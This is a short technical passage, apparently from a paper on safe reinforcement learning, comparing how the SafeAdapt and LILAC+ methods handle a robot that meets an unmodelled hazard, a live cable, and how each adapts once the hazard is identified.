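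Suppose a robot using either method enters a building where a live cable lies on the floor, and nobody has told it about cables. With SafeAdapt, the robot will still avoid the lava when it returns to the old building, but it can touch the cable while learning the new task. The box may even make the cable harder to avoid, if avoiding it requires weights outside their certified ranges. With LILAC+, the robot can also touch the cable, because its cost predictions do not include cables. A contact that adds to the recorded cost shrinks the remaining budget and lowers the limit for each step, but the lower limit still does not block steps towards a cable, because their predicted cost is zero.

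If someone then identifies the cable as a hazard, LILAC+ can immediately block moves towards it with a new constraint. With SafeAdapt, the robot has to learn to avoid the cable before the method can compute a box that preserves this behaviour.
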